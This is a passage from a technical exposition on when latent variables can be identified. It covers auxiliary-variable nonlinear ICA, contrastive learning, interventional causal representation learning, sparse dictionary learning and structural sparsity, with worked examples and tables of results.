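A classifier can tell the segments apart without learning the density ratios precisely, so high accuracy can be misleading. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) tests time-contrastive learning on a constructed data set in which one observed variable nearly determines the segment. The method reached high accuracy but failed to recover the sources.

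### The general theorem

Variances are only one thing that $u$ can change. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a theorem for sources whose distributions depend on $u$ in almost any way. Suppose that rival sources $t$ fit the data, and write $s = v(t)$. Let $q_i(s_i)$ be the change in the log-density of source $i$ between $u_0$ and another value of $u$. The density ratio is also a sum of functions of the individual $t_j$, so its mixed second derivative with respect to $t_j$ and $t_k$ is zero:

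$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\, q_i''(s_i)\; \partial_j v_i\, \partial_k v_i + q_i'(s_i)\; \partial_j\partial_k v_i \,\big] = 0 .$$

At a given point and for a given pair $j, k$, the unknowns in this equation are the $n$ products $\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i$ and the $n$ second derivatives $\partial_j\partial_k v_i$. Changing $u$ changes the coefficients $q_i''$ and $q_i'$ but not the unknowns. If $2n$ values of $u$ besides $u_0$ give linearly independent equations, all the unknowns are zero. In particular, $\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i = 0$, so each true source depends on only one rival source. The argument resembles the one for additive decoders, with values of $u$ in place of pixels.

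The theorem therefore needs $2n+1$ values of $u$ for $n$ sources, or 21 for ten sources. It identifies the sources only up to their order and an invertible function of each one. To estimate the sources, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner train a network to distinguish real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs in which they have shuffled the $u$ values.

The variance example does not meet the theorem's condition. If $q_i$ is a multiple of $s_i^2$, then at a given point $q_i'$ and $q_i''$ are in the same proportion for every $u$, so the equations can never have rank $2n$. A separate theorem covers cases where $u$ changes the weights of $k$ fixed functions in each source's log-density. In these cases, $nk+1$ suitable values of $u$ determine these functions of the sources up to a linear map. A Gaussian source has $k = 1$ if only its variance changes and $k = 2$ if its mean changes too, so ten sources need 11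 values in the first case and 21 in the second.

Khemakhem and colleagues extended this result to data with added noise and to more observed variables than sources. They first showed that two models with the same noisy distribution also have the same distribution without the noise, provided that the noise distribution is the same in both and its characteristic function is almost never zero. The cancellation then works as before, although with noise the data give only a posterior distribution over the sources. They also showed that the linear map reduces to a reordering if the mixing function is smooth enough and either $k \ge 2$, or $k = 1$ and the single function rises in some places and falls in others, as a square does.

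**Shifts in the mean alone.** In one common case, the sources cannot be fully identified however many values the label takes. Suppose each label value shifts the means of Gaussian sources and leaves every variance at 1. The log density ratio between two label values is then a weighted sum of the sources, plus a constant. If we rotate the sources and their means together, the new sources are still independent Gaussians with variance 1 for every label value. The data therefore leave the rotation undetermined, as in factor analysis.

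Khemakhem and colleagues used the theorem to build an identifiable variational autoencoder, in which the prior on the latent variables depends on $u$. They simulated five sources over 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. In the published paper, they also claimed the result for discrete observations, such as yes-or-no answers. They later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, though their experiments suggest it may be true.

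Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner list many candidates for the auxiliary variable $u$, including a class label, an experimental condition, the position of an image patch and the sound that accompanies a video. In a time series, $u$ can be the previous observation. This works even if all the sources have identical distributions, provided that, loosely speaking, their dependence on the past is non-Gaussian enough.

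However, $u$ cannot be a function of the data. For example, if $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $u = x_1$, then $s_1 = u - s_2$, so the sources are no longer independent given $u$. If such a choice did work, anyone could compute $u$ and identify the sources from the data alone, which would contradict the Darmois construction.

### Paired samples

A second view of the same object can also serve as the auxiliary variable $u$. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) applies nonlinear ICA to several views of the same sources, and *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes the second view as a perturbed version of the first. Each possible second view is a value of $u$, so $u$ can take many values.

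Contrastive learning uses such pairs to train image networks. In a typical version, two altered copies of one photograph form a pair. An encoder $f$ turns each image into a vector, and training rewards it for giving paired images similar vectors and unrelated images dissimilar ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that this can recover the latent variables up to a rotation. (In this subsection $f$ is the encoder, and $G$ is the mixing function.)

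Their theorem assumes that the latent points $z$ are spread evenly over a sphere and that the partner $\tilde z$ of a point $z$ has a density proportional to $e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}$. Partners therefore cluster symmetrically around $z$, and more tightly for larger $\kappa$. The same one-to-one mixing function $G$ maps both points to images.

The training loss asks the encoder to pick out the true partner among many unrelated images, using the score $f(x)^\top f(\tilde x)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant. With unlimited unrelated images, the best possible score is the log of $p(\tilde x \mid x)/p(\tilde x)$, up to a term that does not depend on $\tilde x$. The Jacobian of $G$ cancels in this ratio too. Since the latent points are evenly spread, the log-ratio is $\kappa z^\top \tilde z$ plus a constant. Write $h(z) = f(G(z))$ for the vector that the encoder assigns to the latent point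 $z$. If these vectors have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, then

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\; z^\top \tilde z \quad \text{for all } z, \tilde z .$$

If the partners are perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, their images under $h$ are perpendicular and equally long, and the dot product of $h(z)$ with each image is a fixed multiple of the corresponding coordinate of $z$. So $h$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, multiplied by a constant.

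Here the latent points can be recovered only up to a rotation, because any rotation leaves the sphere and the distribution of pairs unchanged. Recovering individual coordinates requires a distribution of pairs in which the axes differ from other directions. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a second theorem for latent points spread evenly over a box. If the density of a partner falls off with, for example, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates (a Laplace distribution), the right loss recovers each coordinate up to order, sign and scale.

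Experiments tested the theorems with ten latent variables mixed by a random neural network. In the case that matched the first theorem, a linear function of the learned vectors explained 99.4% of the variance of the true latent variables, while a linear function of the raw observations explained 67.0%. The result for the learned vectors barely changed when the pairs or the latent distribution violated the assumptions. For example, it was 98.8% with Gaussian latent points in an unbounded space and Gaussian variation within pairs.

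Recovery of single coordinates was less robust. The table gives the average correlation, in percent, between each true coordinate and its match when the latent points fill a box. For the raw observations, this average was 46.6.

| Distribution of partners | Distribution assumed by the loss | Range of the encoder's outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | Box | 98.6 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Box | 99.8 |
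| Laplace | Laplace | Unbounded | 98.6 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Unbounded | 58.3 |
| Laplace | Gaussian | Unbounded | 59.7 |

The result in the second row is good even though Gaussian pairs have no preferred axes, probably because rotations move the corners of the box. Without the box, a loss that assumes a Gaussian does not favor the true axes.

Even linear recovery broke down when the latent points were more concentrated than the partners of a given point, because true partners then look like unrelated samples. Real training pairs probably violate the assumptions in another way. Replacing an image's colour with a random one makes colour irrelevant to the density ratio, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. Zimmermann and colleagues could not measure recovery on natural photographs because the photographs' true factors are unknown, so they used rendered scenes and the outlines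 of pedestrians.

### Interventions on causally related variables

The results so far assume that the latent variables are independent, at least given $u$, but many are not. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give the example of sinks and mirrors, which tend to appear in the same photographs. They propose looking for variables that one can intervene on separately, rather than independent ones. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover such variables, and the causal graph among them, from the data they generate.

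An intervention changes how one latent variable depends on its direct causes, called its parents. A soft intervention alters this dependence in any way, while a perfect (or hard) intervention removes it and gives the variable a new distribution of its own. A do-intervention is a perfect intervention that sets the variable to a constant. The auxiliary variable is the environment, meaning the intervention, if any, under which the data were recorded.

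**Why observation is not enough.** Once the latent variables may depend on one another, independence can no longer rule anything out. In an example from Squires and colleagues, $Z_2$ is a standard Gaussian and $Z_1 = -Z_2 + \varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is another, independent of $Z_2$. The observed variables are

$$x_1 = -2Z_1 + 2Z_2, \qquad x_2 = 2Z_1 - Z_2 .$$

Substituting for $Z_1$ gives $x_1 = -2\varepsilon_1 + 4Z_2$ and $x_2 = 2\varepsilon_1 - 3Z_2$. The independent pair $(\varepsilon_1, Z_2)$ therefore fits the data just as well as the causally linked pair $(Z_1, Z_2)$. Even if the variables were non-Gaussian, linear ICA would return $\varepsilon_1$ and $Z_2$ rather than $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.

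Suppose now that an intervention reduces the variance of $Z_2$ to $\tfrac14$. Both explanations still fit. But the data now reveal $Z_2$ itself. The inverses of the covariance matrices with and without the intervention are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6.25 & 7 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and their difference is a matrix in which every entry is 3. This matrix is 3 times the product of the column $(1,1)$ with its own transpose, which singles out the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and this sum is $Z_2$.

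To identify $Z_1$, we must intervene on it as well. Let a perfect intervention make $Z_1$ a standard Gaussian independent of $Z_2$. The covariance matrix of the data becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & -6 \\ -6 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under this matrix, the only weighted sum uncorrelated with $x_1 + x_2$, up to a constant multiple, is $x_1 + 2x_2$, which equals $2Z_1$. Without the intervention, $x_1 + 2x_2$ has a covariance of −2 with $Z_2$, so the analyst learns that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are normally correlated. The rival pair does not fit, because intervening on its first variable could change only that variable's variance, which would leave $x_1$ with a variance of at least 16 instead of 8.

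**Interventions needed under linear mixing.** Squires and colleagues generalised this to $d$ latent variables related by linear equations. One perfect intervention on each variable, together with data without interventions, is enough to determine the latent variables and their graph. If any variable lacks an intervention, the data cannot distinguish some models. Soft interventions determine only which variables are upstream of which. The proof uses the subtraction in the example. The inverse covariance matrix is a sum of one term per latent variable, and an intervention changes one term, so the difference has rank 1 if the variable has no parents and rank 2 otherwise. The analyst need not know which variable each intervention changed.

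Interventions that act on several variables at once can reduce the number of interventions needed. Suppose the latent variables are numbered in binary, and each binary digit has two interventions, one on all the variables where the digit is 1 and one on all those where it is 0. Any two variables differ in some digit, so for each of them there is an intervention that acts on it and not on the other. This takes $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ interventions, or 20 for a thousand variables. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) reports an earlier proof that this number is enough for do-interventions, and shows that it may not be enough for perfect interventions that leave the variables random. The counterexample has two variables, one intervention on each and no data without interventions.

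*Beyond identifiability* (2026) showed that about $\log d$ environments suffice under its model, even if each changes several variables whose identities are unknown. No method could improve on this order of growth, because finding a causal graph in the worst case requires on the order of $\log d$ interventions even when one observes all $d$ variables and knows which ones each intervention changed.

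**Counts under general mixing.** With a nonlinear mixing function, the Jacobian again cancels from the density ratios, and so does the distribution of every latent variable that the intervention did not change. If environment $k$ is a perfect intervention on $Z_i$ and environment 0 has none, then

$$\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log \tilde p_i(z_i) - \log p_i(z_i \mid \text{parents of } z_i).$$

This ratio still depends on the parents of $Z_i$ as well as on $Z_i$. With a second perfect intervention on the same variable, the density ratio between the two interventions depends on $z_i$ alone. If both interventions make $Z_i$ Gaussian with variance 1, the first with mean 0 and the second with mean 1, the log-ratio of the second density to the first is $z_i - \tfrac12$ at every data point. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves that two perfect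 interventions per latent variable suffice for identifiability under any smooth invertible mixing and any causal model, even if the analyst does not know which two environments share a target.

One intervention per latent variable is sometimes enough for identifiability. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves this for two latent variables when data without interventions are also available. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves it for any number $d$ of latent variables when the causal graph is known, and shows that $d-1$ single-variable interventions are never enough under nonlinear mixing. The Darmois construction suggests why one intervention is not enough for two variables. If $Z_1$ depends on $Z_2$ and nobody intervenes on $Z_1$, we can replace $Z_1$ by its rank among the cases with the same $Z_2$. Since $Z_1$ depends on $Z_2$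 in the same way in every environment, this rank is independent of $Z_2$ in all of them, and the causal link disappears from the model.

If a do-intervention holds $Z_i$ constant, a learned coordinate that is also constant in that environment is a candidate for $Z_i$. Squires and colleagues report that earlier work obtained identifiability for polynomial mixing functions with one do-intervention per variable. For more general functions, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) shows that many do-interventions on the same variable, at values that cover its range, identify it approximately. With enough interventions, the influence of the other latent variables on the learned coordinate falls below any chosen limit.

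### Can anyone check the assumptions?

All these theorems assume that the auxiliary variable changes the latent variables in enough different ways and never changes the mixing function. Because the latent variables and the mixing function are both hidden, these assumptions may seem impossible to verify. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner concede that the requirement of diverse changes is the only assumption of their theorem that is neither weak nor natural.

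That requirement is the easier one to check, because an analyst can compute the matrix $L$ from the fitted model. If $L$ is invertible for one model that fits the data, the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues excludes every rival in the model class. They also point out that $L$ is invertible with probability 1 if the changes in the sources are random and independent. But real changes are often not independent. For example, many sources in a brain recording may become stronger together when the subject wakes up.

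Even when the matrix is invertible, small estimation errors can make the recovered values too inaccurate to use. Suppose that both variances in the earlier example rise from 1 to 4 in one segment, and to 4 and 4.2 in another. The log-ratio between these two segments is about $0.006\,s_2^2$ plus a constant. Even if all the variances are known, finding $s_2^2$ requires multiplying the estimated log-ratio by about 168, so an error of 0.01 in the log-ratio becomes an error of about 1.7 in $s_2^2$.

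Conditional independence and a constant mixing function are harder to check, but extra values of $u$ make them partly testable. If two sources change only in variance, three segments give two log-ratios, each a weighted sum of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ plus a constant. The test needs a fourth segment, whose log-ratio must be a weighted sum of the first two plus a constant. If it is not, the model is wrong, perhaps because an electrode slipped between segments.

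Passing the test does not show that the recovered sources are the real ones. As in linear ICA, an independent pair of sources can fit the data perfectly even when the true variables are dependent mixtures of that pair. Researchers therefore check results on real data against outside knowledge. Khemakhem and colleagues applied their identifiable autoencoder and time-contrastive learning to brain scans, then used the recovered sources to infer which regions influence which. Both methods produced some links that are anatomically impossible as direct connections. Those from the autoencoder could be indirect effects, but those from time-contrastive learning could not.

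For interventions, the doubtful assumption is often that each one changes a single variable. *Beyond identifiability* avoids it by allowing several unknown targets in each environment, although its other assumptions must still hold. Squires and colleagues keep the assumption but describe a hypothesis test for its consequences, which worked well in their experiments. One consequence is that the difference between two inverse covariance matrices has rank at most 2, so a clearly higher rank means the intervention changed more than one variable. In their example, cells are exposed to different small molecules, and each molecule would have to alter a single cellular mechanism. They do not expect all molecules to be so selective, and suggest keeping only those that are.

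## Sparse codes in an overcomplete dictionary

Auxiliary variables and interventions require extra information about each observation. Sparsity requires none. It is the assumption that only a few latent variables are non-zero at any one data point, although different ones may be non-zero at different points. The model is

$$x = Dz,$$

where $x$ has $n$ entries and $D$ is a matrix with $m > n$ columns. The matrix is an overcomplete dictionary, its columns are the atoms, and $z$ is the code of $x$. The code is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero, and the positions of these entries are its support. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, discuss signals that mix sinusoids with isolated spikes. Either kind of atom alone can reproduce any signal, but a mixed signal may need far fewer atoms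 if the dictionary contains both.

Without a sparsity constraint, every $x$ has infinitely many codes, as in overcomplete ICA. Sparsity can make the code unique when $D$ is known. If $D$ is also learned from the data, a separate result must show that no other dictionary fits equally well.

### Three atoms in the plane

Take the atoms $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. If codes are 1-sparse, every data point lies on one of three lines through the origin. The lines meet only at the origin, so each point has exactly one 1-sparse code. For example, the 1-sparse code of $(1,1)$ is $(0, 0, \sqrt2)$.

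Codes with two non-zero entries are not unique, because

$$(2,3) = 2d_1 + 3d_2 = -d_1 + 3\sqrt2\,d_3 = d_2 + 2\sqrt2\,d_3 .$$

Requiring non-negative coefficients removes only the middle solution. A common method still returns an answer by picking the code with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is the last one, with a sum of about 3.83. If the data point came from $2d_1 + 3d_2$, the method returns the wrong atoms.

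Assuming 2-sparse codes also rules out no data, since $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone can produce every point in the plane. Assuming 1-sparse codes does restrict the data, because a single point off the three lines refutes the assumption.

### Spark

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Bruckstein and colleagues credit the term to Donoho and Elad's 2003 paper, *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. In the example, any two atoms are independent, but $d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt2\,d_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3.

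All $k$-sparse codes are unique if and only if the spark exceeds $2k$. If two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same $x$, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. The atoms at those positions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $2k$. Conversely, if some $2k$ or fewer atoms are dependent, a non-trivial combination of them equals zero. We can rearrange this equation to have at most $k$ terms on each side, which gives two $k$-sparse codes for one data point. In the example, moving $\sqrt2\,d_3$ to the other side shows that $(1,1)$ has the 2-sparse codes $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,\sqrt2)$.

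Even when a dictionary has a small spark, the sparsest code can still be identified for some data points. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that a code with fewer non-zero entries than half the spark must be the sparsest one for its data point. An analyst who finds such a code, even by guessing, does not need to look for a sparser one.

The spark is one more than the Kruskal rank, applied here to columns instead of rows. It cannot exceed $n+1$, because any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are dependent. If the entries of $D$ are independent Gaussians, the spark equals $n+1$ with probability 1, no matter how many atoms $D$ has. With such a dictionary of 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions, each signal therefore has at most one code with 50 or fewer non-zero entries.

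This result does not guarantee that codes are stable under noise, because the spark depends only on exact linear dependence. If we add a fourth atom at an angle of one degree to $d_1$, the spark is still 3 and 1-sparse codes are still unique. But the point $(1,0)$ now lies within 0.018 of the new atom's line, so noise of that size can change which atom the code uses. The spark is also NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Confirming directly that a dictionary of 1,000 atoms has unique 5-sparse codes would require checking about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten atoms for linear dependence.

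### Coherence and restricted isometry

The mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|d_i^\top d_j|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

Computing it takes one dot product per pair of atoms, and it gives a lower bound on the spark. Scale the atoms to length 1, and suppose that $p$ of them are dependent, so that $\sum_i c_i d_i = 0$. Let $c_1$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The dot product of this equation with $d_1$ gives

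$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{i>1} c_i\, d_i^\top d_1\Big| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1| ,$$

so $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. Every $k$-sparse code is therefore unique if $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. In the example $\mu \approx 0.71$, and the bound allows $k = 1$ but not $k = 2$, which is the correct answer.

In larger dictionaries, the coherence bound is often much stricter than necessary. The coherence of $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. For 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions this is about 0.095, so the bound can guarantee a unique code only up to five non-zero entries, while the spark of a random dictionary guarantees one up to 50.

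The coherence condition also makes the code easy to find. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but Bruckstein and colleagues prove that two fast methods find it whenever $k < \tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. One adds the atom that most reduces the remaining error, refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, and repeats. The other picks the code whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

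The restricted isometry property, which Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trace to Candès and Tao, considers sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ for $2k$-sparse vectors if

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

for every $2k$-sparse $v$. With $\delta < 1$, no non-zero $v$ of this kind has $Dv = 0$, so $k$-sparse codes are unique. The property also limits the effect of noise. If two $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ both reproduce $x$ to within $\eta$, then $Dz$ and $Dz'$ are at most $2\eta$ apart, and the left-hand inequality gives

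$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \le \frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

For the three atoms and $k=1$, $\delta$ is about 0.71 and the two codes differ by at most $3.7\eta$. Adding the atom one degree from $d_1$ raises the bound to about $162\eta$. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) also concluded, in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, that sparse codes are in general unstable under noise but are stable when they are sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable.

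| Condition | Unique $k$-sparse codes if | Effect of noise of size $\eta$ on the code | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | Spark $> 2k$ (also necessary) | No fixed limit | NP-hard |
| Coherence | $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$ | At most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-(2k-1)\mu}$ | One dot product per pair of atoms |
| Restricted isometry | $\delta < 1$ for $2k$-sparse vectors | At most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ | Every set of $2k$ atoms |

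Random dictionaries satisfy the restricted isometry property with high probability if $n$ is at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$. In high dimensions, this allows far more non-zero entries than coherence does, but confirming the property for a particular dictionary means examining every set of $2k$ atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a condition that is easier to measure because it checks the inequality only for unions of two supports that occur in the data. Their guarantee therefore covers codes from that data distribution, not every $k$-sparse code.

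### When the dictionary must be learned

If $D$ is unknown, the data can at best determine its atoms up to order and scale. The number of atoms must also be limited, because with as many atoms as data points, an analyst could make each data point its own atom and fit the data perfectly with 1-sparse codes.

For 1-sparse codes, one non-zero data point on each atom's line is enough to identify the dictionary up to the order and scaling of its atoms. In the three-atom example, the data lie on three lines, and any three-atom dictionary that fits them must have one atom on each line. But if the codes are 2-sparse, any two non-parallel atoms can reproduce every point in the plane, so the data provide no information about the dictionary.

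For larger $k$, the data lie on $k$-dimensional subspaces, one per support. The proofs first show that a rival dictionary must produce the same subspaces, then find the atoms where the subspaces intersect. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, do the first step with a pigeonhole argument. A rival dictionary with $m$ atoms has $\binom{m}{k}$ possible supports. If more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ data points share a true support, at least $k$ of them must also share a rival support. If any $k$ points with the same true support are linearly independent, these $k$ points span the true subspace, so the rival subspace must equal it.

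Suppose that ten atoms are arranged in a ring, that $k = 2$, and that the data contain only the ten pairs of neighbours. Each pair spans a plane. Assume that the atoms in any two of these pairs, taken together, are linearly independent. Then neighbouring planes meet in the line of their shared atom, and other planes meet only at the origin. Suppose a second dictionary of ten atoms produces the same ten planes, each spanned by two of its atoms. This requires 20 uses of its atoms, and no atom can lie in more than two of the planes, so each atom is used exactly twice and lies on a line where two planes meet. Two of its atoms can't lie on the same line, because they would then have to span a plane together, which parallel atoms can't do. The second dictionary therefore has the same atoms as the original, apart from order and scale.

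Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved the general version. They require that each atom be the only one shared by all the supports containing it, and that every atom appear in the same number $r$ of supports. In the ring, ten of the 45 possible pairs are therefore enough. Earlier theorems, including the one by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, required data from every support. That theorem also assumed that the rival dictionary has a spark above $2k$ and that the rival codes are as varied as the true ones. Hillar and Sommer removed both assumptions.

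The table gives the number of data points that guarantees the dictionary is unique, up to the order and scale of its atoms, among dictionaries with the same number of atoms.

| Theorem | Supports needed | Data points | $m=10$, $k=2$ | $m=100$, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | All | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 135 | $4.5\times10^8$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a given dictionary | All | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 135 | $4.5\times10^8$ |
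| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes that works for every dictionary with spark above $2k$ | All | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 4,050 | $2.8\times10^{16}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | $m$ supports, as in the ring | $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+m$ | 460 | $3.0\times10^{10}$ |

These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small sets of supports, Garfinkle and Hillar found that the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of the number of samples that guarantees success.

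The true number of atoms is rarely known. A rival dictionary with fewer atoms cannot fit the data, but one with extra atoms can fit and still contain most of the original ones. If the rival in the ring example has 12 atoms, at least eight of them must each appear in two pairs, so it contains at least eight of the original atoms. The pigeonhole argument then needs more than 66 data points per pair instead of more than 45.

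The dictionary may be identifiable even when some codes are not. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate vectors $d_1, \dots, d_5$ and $d_6 = d_1 + d_3 + d_5$. The point $d_1 + d_3$ also equals $d_6 - d_5$, so some 2-sparse codes are not unique. Yet if the atoms are arranged in a ring, data points that are each a combination of two neighbours still determine all six atoms.

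**Noise.** In the 1-sparse case, a data point with coefficient $c$ and an error of $\epsilon$ determines its atom to within $\epsilon/|c|$. Garfinkle and Hillar show that for larger $k$, the error in the atoms is also at most proportional to the noise if the noise is below a threshold. If two fits each reproduce the data to within $\eta$, their matched atoms differ by at most $2C_1\eta$. The constant $C_1$ is large if the points that share a support are nearly dependent. It can be calculated from the true dictionary and codes, but not efficiently in general.

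They also prove generic identifiability. If $n \ge 2k$ and the entries of the dictionary and the non-zero coefficients come from continuous distributions, uniqueness and stability hold with probability 1, given enough points on suitable supports. With more data, the theorem extends to the problem of finding the dictionary and codes with the fewest non-zero entries in total, where rival codes need not all be $k$-sparse.

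All these results concern fits that already reproduce the data. Hillar and Sommer note that most learning algorithms solve non-convex problems, so they may stop at a worse solution. Still, experiments suggest that learning often works. In one they describe, researchers multiplied 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images by a random matrix that halved the number of values, then learned a sparse dictionary from the result. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches gave the striped, edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images. This agrees with the theorem, since compression changes the dictionary but not the codes.

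### Atoms that always occur together

The requirement that no two atoms always occur together is unavoidable. Suppose that atoms 1 and 2 are either both active or both inactive at every data point. Then

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2}\,(d_1 + d_2) + \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2}\,(d_1 - d_2),$$

so a dictionary with the atoms $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$ fits the data with codes that are at least as sparse. Any other two independent vectors in the same plane work too. More data cannot help, because every data point involves only the plane. If the two coefficients always have the same ratio, a single atom can replace the pair.

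The problem also arises when the dependence goes only one way. Suppose that atom 2 occurs only with atom 1, but atom 1 also occurs alone. The data can determine atom 1, but for any number $c$,

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 - c z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 + c\,d_1),$$

so atom 2 is known only up to adding a multiple of atom 1. Hierarchies have this form. For example, a "dog" atom might occur only when an "animal" atom does.

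Learning methods resolve the ambiguity by favouring sparser codes, so they can fail to recover the hierarchy. Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular with length 1, and both coefficients equal 1 for a dog, so that they sum to 2. A combined atom, $(d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$, represents the dog with a single coefficient of about 1.41. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients therefore favours the combined atom, and the "animal" atom becomes active only for animals that are not dogs.

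Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this is a general property of the usual learning objective, which adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients to the reconstruction error. At an optimum, no atom is active only when another is active. Strongly correlated atoms can still be stable if each one's coefficient covers its full range while the other is inactive. Nelson and colleagues likewise assume in their theory of sparse autoencoders that no two atoms always occur together.

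### What sparsity replaces

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries do not assume that the entries of the code are independent or non-Gaussian. In the three-atom example, exactly one atom is active at each data point, so the entries are dependent, and the active coefficient may be Gaussian. The data still determine both the dictionary and the codes. In the ring, an active atom always has an active neighbour, so the entries are again strongly dependent. Uniqueness depends instead on each atom appearing in enough different combinations of active atoms.

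However, the theorems assume exact sparsity, or noise below a threshold. Suppose that the data are a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, with no sparse structure. A dictionary of 180 atoms spaced one degree apart has an atom's line within half a degree of every data point, so a 1-sparse code can reproduce each point to within 0.9% of its length. Turning all the atoms by a third of a degree gives a different dictionary that fits just as well. A small reconstruction error with sparse codes therefore does not show that the atoms are real. Dorrell finds the same effect in the limit of very large dictionaries, where learning divides the data ever more finely until each direction in the data has its own atom.

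## Sparse dependence between hidden and observed variables

In a sparse code, only a few latent variables are non-zero at any one data point. Under sparse dependence, every latent variable can be active all the time, but each observed variable depends on only some of them. For example, suppose ten people talk at once in a large hall, and each microphone picks up only the nearest voices. The dependence is sparse, but the code is not, because all ten voices are always active.

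For a smooth mixing function $x = f(s)$, $x_i$ depends on $s_j$ if the Jacobian entry $\partial f_i/\partial s_j$ is non-zero for at least one value of $s$. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) used the pattern of these dependencies to prove an identifiability theorem for nonlinear mixing. The theorem requires neither an auxiliary variable nor a particular formula for $f$.

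### The condition, and two patterns

The structural sparsity condition requires that for every latent variable there is a set of observed variables whose only common cause is that latent variable. It is enough to check the set of all observed variables that the latent variable influences. The condition therefore holds exactly when, of any two latent variables, each influences some observed variable that the other does not.

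Suppose that $x_1$ depends on latent variables 1 and 2, $x_2$ on 2 and 3, and $x_3$ on 1 and 3. Then $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only latent variable 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only 2, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only 3. The condition therefore holds, even though every observed variable depends on two latent variables.

Now suppose there are two latent variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, where $x_1$ depends only on $s_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ depend on both. $s_1$ satisfies the condition because of $x_1$. But every observed variable that depends on $s_2$ also depends on $s_1$, so no set of observed variables isolates $s_2$. We can replace $s_2$ with $s_1 + s_2$ and rewrite $x_2$ and $x_3$ as functions of $s_1$ and this sum without changing which observed variables depend on which latent variables. The 2022 theorem requires the condition to hold for every latent variable, so it does not apply here, even to $s_1$.

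### Counting dependencies

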